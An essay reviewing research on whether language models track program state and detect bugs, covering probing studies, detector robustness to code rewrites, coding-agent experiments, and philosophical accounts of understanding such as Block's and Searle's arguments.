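*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) lists three possibilities for language models in general: they simulate each change step by step, they approximate the result with many rules of thumb, or they only seem to track state. The paper tested models on tasks that reorder a list of objects several times and found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, attributes their grasp of program state to statistical regularities in code and expects it to fail on unfamiliar structures. The review offers no experiment to support this claim, and the copied values in Wu and colleagues' model are evidence that a transformer can do more than rely on such regularities.

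The models may also delay working out the effects of changes until the result is needed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied texts in which objects move between boxes, using Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. If a model tracked every box as it read, a probe should recover the contents of all the boxes from the activity at the last token. The probes could recover only the contents of the box in question. The models seem to collect the relevant changes once it is clear which box matters. If they treat code the same way, a bug feature might have no access to a variable's value until a later line uses that variable.

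Even when the right value is present, a model may not use it properly. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. They trained a probe at every layer to read the answer. They also copied the activity at the last token into a run on the same question without the code, to test whether the remaining layers could produce the answer from it. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe succeeded an average of 10.7 layers before the copying test did, a gap of more than a third of the model's depth. They then compared loops with equivalent programs in which every repetition was written out. The answer became readable at about the same depth in both, but the model's processing of the two versions diverged before it could use the answer. The model was therefore sensitive to how the programs were written, even though they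 did the same thing.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a related result for six models that followed a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe of its internal activity still found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as random guessing among the candidate values. But the right value was often the model's own second choice, and no probe was more accurate than the model's scores for its possible answers. The activity thus contained a competing candidate, not a hidden, more reliable calculation.

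Models also make mistakes of this kind when they write out their reasoning. In tests for *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025), they tended to summarize the purpose of each part of a program instead of executing the program instruction by instruction. In one such summary, a model identified a sorting algorithm but missed that it sorted only odd numbers. If the programmer had meant to sort all the numbers, the code would have a silent bug, and a model that relies on the familiar outline would overlook it.

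Training models on program execution helps them track what code does. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) describes models trained on traces, which are records of a program's state after each step. A Llama model without this training predicted the complete state after a line correctly only 10.6 percent of the time. Models trained on traces correctly predicted which line would run next 99.5 percent of the time, though they still had trouble predicting variables when they had to skip several steps. So training on ordinary code may leave a model only partly able to track state, and results for one model don't necessarily apply to others with different training.

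### A program traced line by line

Here is a program that should print the average of two prices:

```python
prices = [4, 6]
count = len(prices)
total = 0
while count > 0:
    total += prices[count - 1]
    count -= 1
print(total / count)
```

No line looks wrong, and `total / count` is the usual way to write an average. The fault appears only when one follows the values. Leaving out the checks of the loop condition, the program runs like this:

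| Line that runs | `count` afterward | `total` afterward |
|---|---|---|
| `prices = [4, 6]` | – | – |
| `count = len(prices)` | 2 | – |
| `total = 0` | 2 | 0 |
| `total += prices[count - 1]` | 2 | 6 |
| `count -= 1` | 1 | 6 |
| `total += prices[count - 1]` | 1 | 10 |
| `count -= 1` | 0 | 10 |
| `print(total / count)` | 0 | 10 |

The last line divides 10 by 0, and Python stops with a ZeroDivisionError. To predict this, a detector only has to register that `count` is zero after the loop, which is true for a list of any length. It doesn't need the exact total. Jin and Rinard probed for simplified states of this sort, such as the robot's direction without the rest of the grid.

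If the line `count = len(prices)` is repeated just before the last line, the program prints 5.0, the right answer. A detector that responds to suspicious phrases should respond the same way to both versions, because the repair only adds a copy of a line that was already there. A detector that tracks state should be active at the final `count` in the faulty version and inactive there in the repaired one. Moving the extra line up to just before the loop makes the program fail again, even though it contains the same lines as the repaired version, and the state-tracking detector should be active again.

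Wu and colleagues' method could show whether a model uses this information. A researcher would copy the model's activity at the final `count` from the repaired program into the faulty one. If the model then predicted 5.0 instead of a traceback, it would be relying on the tracked value. If a bug feature in a later layer also stopped activating, that feature would depend on the value too.

Tracking state isn't enough to detect silent bugs. Suppose a programmer notices the division by zero and changes the last line to `print(total / (count + 1))`. The program now runs without an error and prints 10.0, so a detector that only tracks values would not flag the bug.

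## Bug finding in rewritten code

Renaming `count` to `k` and `total` to `s` in the averaging program doesn't change any value at any step, so the program still divides by zero. A model that follows the values should find the bug as easily under the new names, but one that relies on recognizing familiar averaging code may not. Researchers can therefore test a model without looking inside it, by rewriting a program so that it runs as before and asking again where the bug is.

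### Keeping the bug and removing it

The usual rewrites rename variables, change comments, add code that never runs, or reorder parts that don't depend on each other. A rewrite T preserves the behavior of a program P if T(P) and P give the same result, or raise the same error, on every input. Nobody can try every input, so researchers run the same tests on both versions, which can miss differences. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study of bug detectors that found many published rewrites accidentally change what the code does. A model may be right to change its answer on such a program.

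A detector that calls every program faulty gives the same answer however the code is rewritten, so stable answers aren't enough to show that a model detects bugs. Researchers also have to repair the bug, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the answer changes. Matched pairs of buggy and repaired code can be used to test directions inside a model in the same way.

Older detectors did well on rewritten code that kept the bug, but badly when someone had removed it. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) took six small language models that other researchers had developed for code and trained them to flag C functions with security flaws. The models' accuracy on a standard test set ranged from 63 to 69 percent. Rewriting the functions without removing the flaws lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points on average.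 On an equal mix of flawed functions and their repaired versions, average accuracy fell to 43 percent.

A detector that gives both versions of a function the same verdict is right about one of them and scores 50 percent. A lower score means that it reverses more pairs, calling the repaired version flawed and the flawed one safe, than it gets entirely right. CodeBERT, one of the six detectors, scored 29.4 percent. The share of pairs it reversed was therefore 41 percentage points higher than the share it got entirely right (1 − 2 × 0.294 ≈ 0.41), so it reversed at least 41 percent of them. Repairs often add a check, and extra checks may have been more common in the functions labeled as flawed in training, but the study doesn't establish why CodeBERT reversed so many pairs.

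Detectors trained on rewritten functions learned to ignore particular edits, so the training helped only when the test used the same kind of rewrite. In that case, the detectors regained about 69 percent of the accuracy they had lost. When the test used a different kind, they lost about 30 percent more accuracy than detectors without the extra training.

*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance in five detectors. Edits that preserved the flaw changed only about 2 percent of the verdicts, but the detectors still labeled the code vulnerable in about 84 percent of cases after edits that removed the flaw.

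### Labels that the function can't settle

Some of these detectors learned from labels that nobody could have derived from the code provided. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) examined 300 functions labeled as vulnerable in three popular datasets. Only 151 contained the flaw, and identifying it always required information from outside the function. One example divides by an argument called `num_splits`, which is a fault only if a caller can pass zero, and the function alone doesn't show whether any caller can. The researchers also examined 90 functions labeled as safe and could invent contexts that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

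They then trained a simple classifier on word counts alone. The table compares its F1 scores with the best published scores and with the score from flagging every function, which depends only on the share of positive labels.

| Dataset | Labeled vulnerable | F1, flag everything | F1, word counts | F1, best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
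| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On BigVul, word counts come close to the best score even though they can't show what a program does. On Devign, F1 is uninformative because flagging every function beats the word counts. Accuracy is more useful there. Word counts reached 63 percent, compared with 68 percent for the best detector and 52 percent for calling every function safe. On DiverseVul, the word counts were almost useless. Risse and colleagues concede that they have shown only that a detector could score well on two of the datasets by relying on such cues, not that the published detectors do.

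### Asking for the faulty line

General language models can take a description of the program along with the code, which makes the question fairer. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) started with 1,307 Python and Java programs, each with a description and at least 50 lines of code. They inserted one-line faults of four kinds: a loop that stops a step too early or too late, a misplaced return, a swapped arithmetic operator, and a swapped logical operator. They then asked ten models for the number of the faulty line. When a model succeeded, they rewrote the program without changing the fault and asked the same model again in a fresh session.

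Their main example places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Part of the check looks like this, with the other lines left out:

```python
# Before
def is_safe(board, row, col):
    for i, j in zip(range(row, n - 1), range(col, -1, -1)):
        if board[i][j] == 1:
            return False
    return True

# After
def is_safe(final_result, row, col):
    # This function checks how many queens are on the board.
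    for i, j in zip(range(row, n - 1), range(col, -1, -1)):
        if final_result[i][j] == 1:
            return False
    return True
```

The bug is `n - 1`, which should be `n`. The loop follows a diagonal down and to the left but never reaches the bottom row, so it misses a queen there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found this line in the first version. In the second version, where the outer function also had a misleading name, it instead identified a later line, `result.append(list())`, as the bug.

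Haroon and colleagues count the second answer as wrong. But in Python, `list()` creates an empty list, so the line as printed would store an empty list in place of each solution. If the complete program contains the same line, Claude found a real bug that the answer key didn't include. This could happen with any program that already had a bug before the researchers inserted theirs.

Across 750,013 tasks, the models failed to find the same fault again in 78 percent of cases after the code was rewritten. They found it 29 percent of the time when the rewrite introduced misleading names, 26 percent when it added misleading comments and 20 percent when it added dead code. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved on older ones by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

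The 78 percent figure probably overstates the effect of rewriting. The researchers kept only programs on which a model had succeeded once, and some of those successes were luck. Let q be the chance that a model finds the fault in a given program on a single run. Among programs where it succeeded once, its expected success on a second run of the unchanged program is

E[q²] / E[q]

where E is the average over all programs. Suppose q is 0.9 for a fifth of the programs and 0.15 for the rest. The average is 0.30, the average of the squares is 0.18, and the expected success is 0.60. The model would then fail to find 40 percent of the faults again without any rewriting. Haroon and colleagues report no second run on unchanged programs, so nobody can subtract this loss. It would be zero if the models always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

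The scoring also requires an exact line number in programs that average 250 lines. A model that recognizes the fault but miscounts the lines is marked wrong, and dead code changes the count. Miscounting might also help explain why 56 percent of the faults that models found were in the first quarter of the program and only 6 percent were in the last quarter.

Finally, the figure counts only losses, because the researchers never rewrote programs on which a model had failed. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of code for hardware design, counts both losses and gains. Renaming raised the overall accuracy of one small model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, by 9.8 percentage points, even though the model then failed on 19.5 percent of the cases it had previously got right. A model can therefore depend on names even when changing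 them doesn't lower its average accuracy.

Still, chance doesn't fully explain Haroon and colleagues' results. In Python programs, accuracy fell from 43 percent with one rewrite to 29 percent with eight. If the models had only been answering inconsistently, accuracy should have stayed the same. The size of the effect remains uncertain, but these models did depend on parts of the text unrelated to the fault.

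### Coding agents in 2026

Agents, which are models that can search a codebase and run commands, lose much less performance on some tasks when code is rewritten. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing 54 real software problems. It combined four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, with two agent programs and two benchmarks, for 16 configurations. For every problem, the agent ran 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The fault-finding study lacks such repeated runs.

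The success rate fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 configurations. Some rewrites added decoys, which were dead code containing a word from the problem description, so a search for that word would find them. When there were too many decoys, agents often noticed and restored the original files, so the researchers limited the number. The rewrites targeted a median of only about 7 percent of the lines, and their effect was concentrated in a few problems. Even where the success rate stayed about the same, agents sometimes needed more steps and cost more to run.

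Models also do fairly well when asked what a program will output. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that frontier models predict the outputs in published benchmarks with over 99 percent accuracy. Most models stay as accurate when the program is rewritten, though some frontier models do not. Models had more trouble when the inputs were changed, especially when the new input made the program raise an error. This weakness is some evidence against the view that models represent failure in general.

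Finding security flaws in large codebases is harder. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, rewrote C and C++ projects with known flaws, using 21 kinds of change that programmers often make, such as moving repeated statements into a shared function. They reran each project's tests and confirmed that the flaw was still there. The rates below are averages over the 21 kinds of change, and three of the rates are calculated from the relative drops the paper reports.

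| Model | Original code | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 10.0% | 6.2% |

Strong models lost at least as large a share of their successes as weak ones. With four times the computation budget, GPT-5.6 Sol still did about 20 points worse on the rewritten code. Standard artificial rewrites affected it to very different degrees. New formatting left its success rate at 66.7 percent, dead code lowered it to 53.3 percent, and confusing variable names lowered it to 23.3 percent.

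The experiment used only 17 or 18 codebases per rewrite, so the margin of error for a single rewrite is well over ten points. Some rewrites also add checks or default values, which can change what a program does in unusual cases that the tests don't cover.

A more important problem with the choice of projects is that Zhu and colleagues used only flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found in the original code. If the model's success depends partly on how a program is written, this choice favors code written in ways that suit it, and almost any change will lower its success. One of their smaller experiments fits this explanation. Success also fell when they made four of the changes in the opposite direction, for instance by copying shared code back to the places that used it. Repeated runs matter too, because GPT-5.6 Sol had found all of these flaws once, with more generous settings, but found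 them only 63.3 percent of the time when it tried again on the same code.

So the drop shows that success depends on how the code is written, not that the rewritten code is harder in general. In one project, the only change between two successive versions was a small reorganization that put two function calls in separate files. The agent found the flaw in the earlier version but followed a false lead in the later one.

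### Memory and new bugs

An agent that finds a known flaw may have memorized it. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) tests this possibility on Defects4J and GitBug-Java, two of the datasets behind the Java bug classifiers. Each model tried to repair each bug ten times in its original form and ten times after the code was rewritten. The study then compared the drop in success with the probability each model assigned to the original code. The survey mentioned above reports that the two were correlated, as expected if some repairs of the original code were memorized.

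A model can't remember a fault that was newly inserted into an existing program, but it may remember the correct program. Many solutions to the queens problem are public, and a model that remembers one containing `n` could find the faulty `n - 1` by comparing the two texts, without working out which squares the loop visits. Misleading names would make that comparison harder, so they could lower the success rate even of a model that never followed the program's values.

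An unreported bug in real software is better evidence in this respect, because there is no corrected version of that program to remember. Zhu and colleagues treat it as established that agents can find such bugs in widely used programs, citing Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Finding one rules out recall of a published report or fix for that bug, but the model may still be recognizing a familiar kind of fault in a new place. For example, thousands of public fixes add a missing check before a division, and a model that has learned this pattern can notice the same omission in a program it has never seen. The same code may also exist in another project whose programmers have already fixed it.

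Human reviewers also recognize familiar types of fault, so doing this isn't necessarily shallow. It matters more whether the model can tell a division that might be by zero from one where an earlier line already rules out zero. A researcher would test this by adding such a line, as in the repaired averaging program, and asking the model again.

Running the program can confirm that a bug is real, but it can't show how the model found it. A list of confirmed bugs also leaves out false alarms, which are needed to calculate precision. Zhu and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how common false alarms can be. They examined 109 failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on rewritten code from six projects. In 80 percent, the agent finished with a report that didn't hold up when checked, and in the rest it ran out of budget. If the same share applied to all its failures on rewritten code, about 51 of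 every 100 runs would end in a false report and 37 in a correct one, for a precision of 37/88, or 0.42. An automatic check can reject false reports before they reach the software's maintainers, but a model that needs the check has not reliably distinguished real bugs from imagined ones.

### When the answer and the feature differ

A model's answers are only indirect evidence about a feature inside it. If a model stops finding a bug after someone renames the variables, the feature may have stopped activating, or it may still activate without affecting the answer. If the model still finds the bug, it may have used something other than the feature.

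Written reasoning is one such alternative. GPT-5.6 Sol found 63.3 percent of the flaws in the original code with high reasoning effort, but only 20.0 percent without reasoning. Since the weights were the same in both cases and attention carries information only forward, a feature at the tokens of a program that comes before the reasoning would be equally active with or without it. The extra successes must come from what the model works out afterward. This evidence is indirect because Zhu and colleagues recorded no features. Their agents also read files between steps of reasoning, so the reasoning could affect how the agents processed later files.

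An agent can also run the code. If it then reads a ZeroDivisionError, it can locate the bug from the message, and a feature that responds only to error text would also activate. The agent's success would be little evidence of whether the feature had responded to the bug before the program ran.

Results from Ribeiro and colleagues give more direct evidence of a useful internal signal that the model's answers don't reflect. In the task about odd numbers at even positions, an internal direction ranked the correct program above the failed attempt, while neither the model's probabilities nor its stated confidence did. The direction also did better than both over HumanEval as a whole. Even if it partly depends on who wrote each program, the model had information that would have improved its choices, and its stated confidence didn't reflect that information.

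The reverse also occurs: the dimensions that controlled gpt-oss-20b's verdicts didn't reliably indicate whether those verdicts were right once the programming language changed.

### Recording both on the same programs

A researcher could connect the two kinds of evidence by recording a feature's activation and the model's answer on the same rewritten programs. This requires an open model, a candidate bug feature in that model, and a few hundred new programs, each with a correct and a faulty version. Half of the faults should be silent. The researcher would apply every rewrite to both versions, run the tests to check that only the faulty one fails, and ask the model whether each version does what the program's description requires.

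For each pair, let F be the feature's value at the end of the faulty program minus its value at the end of the correct one, before ReLU. Let p be the probability that the model calls a program faulty, and let A be the difference in ln(p/(1 − p)) between the two versions. The researcher measures A once when the model must answer immediately and once after written reasoning. With invented numbers, the averages might be:

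| Version | F | A, immediate answer | A, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Dead code added | 1.9 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Variables renamed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

In this example, adding dead code barely changes the feature's activation, but the model's immediate answer no longer reflects that activation. Renaming the variables stops the feature from activating, which suggests that it depended on names. The model still finds the bug by reasoning, so a researcher who looked only at the final answers would wrongly conclude that the feature still activated after both rewrites.

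Each unchanged program needs several runs to show how much the answers vary when the code stays the same. The unchanged programs can also be used to test whether the model's answers depend on the feature. While the model reads the faulty program, the researcher sets the feature to the value it has on the correct program and measures A again. If A for the immediate answer falls from 3.0 to nearly zero, that answer depends on the feature. If A after reasoning stays near 4.0 under the same change, the model doesn't need the feature when it reasons first.

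The feature may also activate while the model writes its reasoning. Suppose it is inactive throughout the averaging program and activates only when the model writes that `count` is zero at the division. The feature would then be responding to a conclusion the model had already reached by other means.

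## Whether representing bugs amounts to understanding them

Suppose a feature meets all the conditions for representing bugs. It is active on many kinds of faulty program, including those with silent bugs, and the model relies on it when it judges and repairs code. Its activity would still indicate only that something is wrong. Understanding usually takes more, because it concerns how things are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, while knowing very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* describes the same gap between knowing that the coffee spilled and understanding why.

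### Concepts, states of the world and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models. In conceptual understanding, a model connects the different appearances of one thing. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects things with facts about them and tracks changes in those facts. In principled understanding, it connects many facts through a rule that generates them. They associate the last tier with circuits, groups of components that together carry out a reusable calculation.

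A single feature can reach the conceptual tier if it responds to undefined names, wrong types and silent bugs alike, and if later layers use it. It still depends on the rest of the network because, according to Beckmann and Queloz, mastering a concept includes mastering its connections to other concepts, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried". A concept of a bug should connect to what the program was meant to do and to possible repairs. Those connections are in the weights through which the feature activates other features. Without them, the feature would only sort programs into two groups.

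For bugs, the state-of-the-world tier includes lasting facts, such as that Python can't add text to a number, and changing ones, such as the value of `count` at a particular line. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate changing facts with a network that learned Othello from lists of moves. One Othello move can flip several discs, so a disc placed three moves ago may have changed color since, much as a variable's value may have changed. When researchers altered the network's internal activity to flip a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The network needed separate directions for the 64 squares and a way to update them, which no single feature could provide. Beckmann and Queloz caution that Othello is a small, closed world, and report that the network seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, where simpler rules may be enough.

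Their main example of a principle comes from a small transformer that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is one full turn plus 13. At first it memorized its training examples and got new sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers found that the network had learned a circuit that converts numbers into angles and adds the angles. They tracked the circuit's growth during training by disabling it, and then everything else. The circuit formed while the network still relied on memorized answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped once a penalty on large weights had removed those answers.

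Loops that skip an item or run too far have a comparable principle. Suppose a program adds up a list `xs` of n items like this:

```python
total = 0
for i in range(a, b):
    total += xs[i - c]
```

`range(a, b)` counts from a to b − 1, so the loop reads positions a − c to b − 1 − c. The list has positions 0 to n − 1. If the list has at least one item, the loop therefore reads positions 0 to n − 1, each once and in order, exactly when a = c and b = n + c. For the list [5, 8, 7], where n = 3, this gives:

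| a | b | c | Positions read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 20, correct |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 20, correct |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1, 2 | 15, first item missing |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | IndexError |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 27, last item counted twice |

In Python, position −1 means the last item, so the program in the bottom row has a silent bug. Negative positions also allow exceptions to the rule. With a = 0, b = 3 and c = 3, for example, the loop reads positions −3, −2 and −1, which are the same three items, so the total is correct. One rule explains two silent bugs and a crash that look different, and it also covers combinations of a, b and c that a programmer has never seen. A model that had only memorized `range(1, len(xs))` as suspicious would catch the missing first item but might miss the doubled last one.

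A circuit would have to make this comparison, though a feature could carry the result to later layers. Beckmann and Queloz mention a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compares the number of characters in a line with the line's maximum length to predict when the line will break. They don't describe a circuit for loop-bound errors or any other bug.

They also distinguish crystallized understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, from fluid understanding, in which a model works out a new principle while it reads. An invented language whose `range(a, b)` includes b could test fluid understanding. The correct upper bound would then be n + c − 1, and a model with only a fixed rule for Python would call correct loops faulty.

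### Explaining a bug and answering what-if questions

Other philosophers describe understanding as a set of abilities. On Alison Hills's account, a person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* reports that virtually all philosophers think someone can memorize an accurate explanation without understanding it, and that someone who does this lacks the ability to reason with it.

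*Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge that involves a characteristic mental act of "grasping". That word is a metaphor, and *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) cites James Woodward's proposal for making it literal. Under this proposal, someone who grasps how things are connected can answer questions about what would have happened if something had been different.

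For the loop that reads `xs[i]` for every `i` in `range(1, len(xs))`, these abilities amount to a checklist:

1. Locate the fault. It is in the starting value of `range`, given that `total` starts at 0.
2. Explain it. Python numbers positions from 0, so the loop skips the first item.
3. Predict the failure. The list [5, 8, 7] gives 15 instead of 20, but [0, 8, 7] gives the right answer because the missing item is zero.
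4. Repair it. `range(len(xs))` includes the first item.
5. Say what else would have avoided it. The loop would have been correct if `total` had started at `xs[0]`, but not if the variables had had other names.

The last item leads to a useful new case:

```python
total = xs[0]
for i in range(1, len(xs)):
    total += xs[i]
```

This program contains the same loop as the faulty one, but it is correct for any list with at least one item. A reader who has learned only that such loops are suspicious will wrongly report a bug, while one who understands the fault will see that the first item is already in the total and may also point out that an empty list now causes an error.

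A model could pass every item on the checklist for a famous bug by recalling a discussion of it, so the test programs have to be new. The checklist also tests the whole model. A feature can't explain a fault or propose a repair, though it may contribute to both. To measure its contribution, a researcher could hold the feature at its usual value for correct code and score the five abilities separately. If the model then found fewer faults but still explained the ones pointed out to it, the feature would be helping with detection but doing little for explanation.

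### A machine that looks up its answers

On an account that equates understanding with ability, a model that passes the whole checklist understands bugs. On other accounts, passing is only evidence of understanding. Chen and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations in a table and is right on 83 percent of the test inputs. The other calculates the distance as ½gt², ignoring air resistance, and is right on 76 percent. The first program understands falling better if understanding is just test performance, but if performance is only evidence, the second may understand it better because it contains the relation between distance and time.

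The best-known argument that performance is only evidence comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981). Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. A huge team of programmers has written down every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

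Block writes about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, but his argument also applies to understanding. A similar machine that stored every short program, along with a description of its faults and a suitable repair, would pass the checklist without working anything out.

One objection is that such a machine couldn't exist. Block cites an estimate that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he opposes is about what intelligence is. Another objection is that his argument favors minds like ours. But he rules out only one way of producing answers, and would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. A third response is to count a system as intelligent only if it avoids storing or searching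 an exponentially growing number of possibilities. Block replies that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his conclusion, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. If so, a sufficiently thorough test of behavior might be enough after all. For bugs, such a test would need to include new kinds of program, follow-up questions and changes to the specification. But this reply is open to objection too, because Block's programmers could in principle have prepared answers to all of those.

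The size objection matters more for real models than for Block's argument. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^150 possible programs of 50 tokens. Even if only one in 10^50 is sensible code, no model could store the remaining 10^100. A model that finds faults in a large and varied set of new programs must therefore do more than look them up. It could still rely on a collection of rough rules, and Block mentions a machine that combines a smaller store of conversations with a bag of tricks. He also admits he can't say exactly what richer processing intelligence requires. His argument makes evidence about features and circuits relevant, but it doesn't determine which ones would be enough.

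### Searle's objection to symbols

If John Searle's Chinese room argument is right, all this evidence is irrelevant. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and receiving messages in Chinese. He follows a book of instructions to choose which symbols to send back, and readers outside believe he understands Chinese. Searle concludes that following rules for symbols, however good the rules, is not enough for understanding.

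Searle's argument applies whatever the book contains. The book could list stored replies, or it could tell the person in the room how to trace a program line by line and compare the result with the program's specification. Either way, he wouldn't know that he was looking for a bug. If Searle is right, neither a bug feature nor a circuit for loop bounds could amount to understanding, because both are parts of a calculation that someone could carry out by hand. Bender and Koller's objection is narrower, since training on inputs and outputs could answer it.

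The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorize the book and do all the work in his head, so that he would be the whole system, and he would still know no Chinese. Defenders of the reply think that even then, his saying he doesn't understand Chinese wouldn't settle the question, because he can report only what he understands in the ordinary way, not what the process he carries out might understand.

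Searle also compared a program for understanding to a simulation of a storm, which gets no one wet. But simulating some processes is the same as carrying them out. A simulated addition of 2 and 3 yields 5, and a program that works out that `count` is zero has actually worked it out. The disagreement is therefore about whether understanding is more like a storm or more like addition. Someone who agrees with Searle can still accept that a detector that tracks values differs from one that responds to misspellings, while denying that either understands anything.

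### Correct definitions and wrong applications

One objection based on experiments is that models may combine right and wrong answers in ways that people don't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so a few good questions will reveal it.

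"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines the correct interpretation of a concept as one that correctly labels every relevant text as valid or invalid. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that is correct on those questions is correct everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every keystone question correctly but gets other cases wrong. Passing the keystone questions then shows that a person understands the concept, but not that the model does.

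The researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could recognize examples, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit a text to fit or not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognized that its own words didn't rhyme.

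| Task after a correct definition | Reported failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize examples | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Produce examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The rates in the middle column aren't directly comparable. For recognition, where guessing is right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that a rate of 1 would mean chance. The models were therefore right about 73 percent of the time on that task, well above guessing but far below their score on definitions.

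They also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether the text was an example. On average, the two responses conflicted in about 11 percent of cases (0.22 on the same doubled scale). The rate was 32 percent (0.64) for GPT-4o and less than 2 percent (0.03) for the reasoning model o3-mini, so much of this inconsistency is not common to all language models.

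The claim that people don't fail in this way has less support than the claim that models do. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They show mistakes they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But a student can also memorize a definition and be unable to use it, which is why philosophers don't accept rote explanations as understanding. The researchers recognize that one correct definition may be too weak a test of understanding, so they tried requiring several correct classifications as well. This improved the models' later answers only modestly, so the weakness of definitions doesn't explain the whole result.

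None of the 32 concepts came from programming, and the models are from 2024 and early 2025, but the design could easily be applied to code and current models. A researcher could ask a model to define an off-by-one error (a loop or index that is wrong by one position), then pick out functions that contain one, write a new function that contains one, and fix one in another function. Tests could check most of the answers, reducing the need for human judges. The researcher could also record whether a bug feature is active when the model rereads the faulty function it just wrote. If the feature is active but the model calls the function correct, the model has represented the fault but not used that information in its answer.

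### Whether human expertise is pattern recognition too

One response to all these objections is that their standard for understanding is too high. An experienced programmer often suspects a bug in `range(1, len(xs))` before working out what the loop does, because she has seen many such loops go wrong. If human expertise is learned pattern recognition, calling a model a pattern matcher wouldn't show that it lacks understanding.

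This argument is right about the word "pattern", but some detectors are still better than others. A detector for the phrase `range(1, len(xs))` wrongly flags the program whose total starts at `xs[0]`. A detector for the relation a = c and b = n + c does too, unless it takes the starting total into account. The programmer may make the same mistake at first, then look at the line above and change her mind. So asking whether a system understands bugs or only matches patterns comes down to asking which patterns it uses, how widely they apply, and whether it can correct a first impression.

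Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely heavily on shortcuts, but think people differ from models in being able to override a shortcut and look for a few principles that explain many cases. This is plausible for a model that has to answer at once, but less clear for one that reasons in writing, because it can check its first impression. GPT-5.6 Sol found about three times as many security flaws with reasoning as without it, though this doesn't show whether it found the extra flaws by applying principles or by trying more shortcuts.

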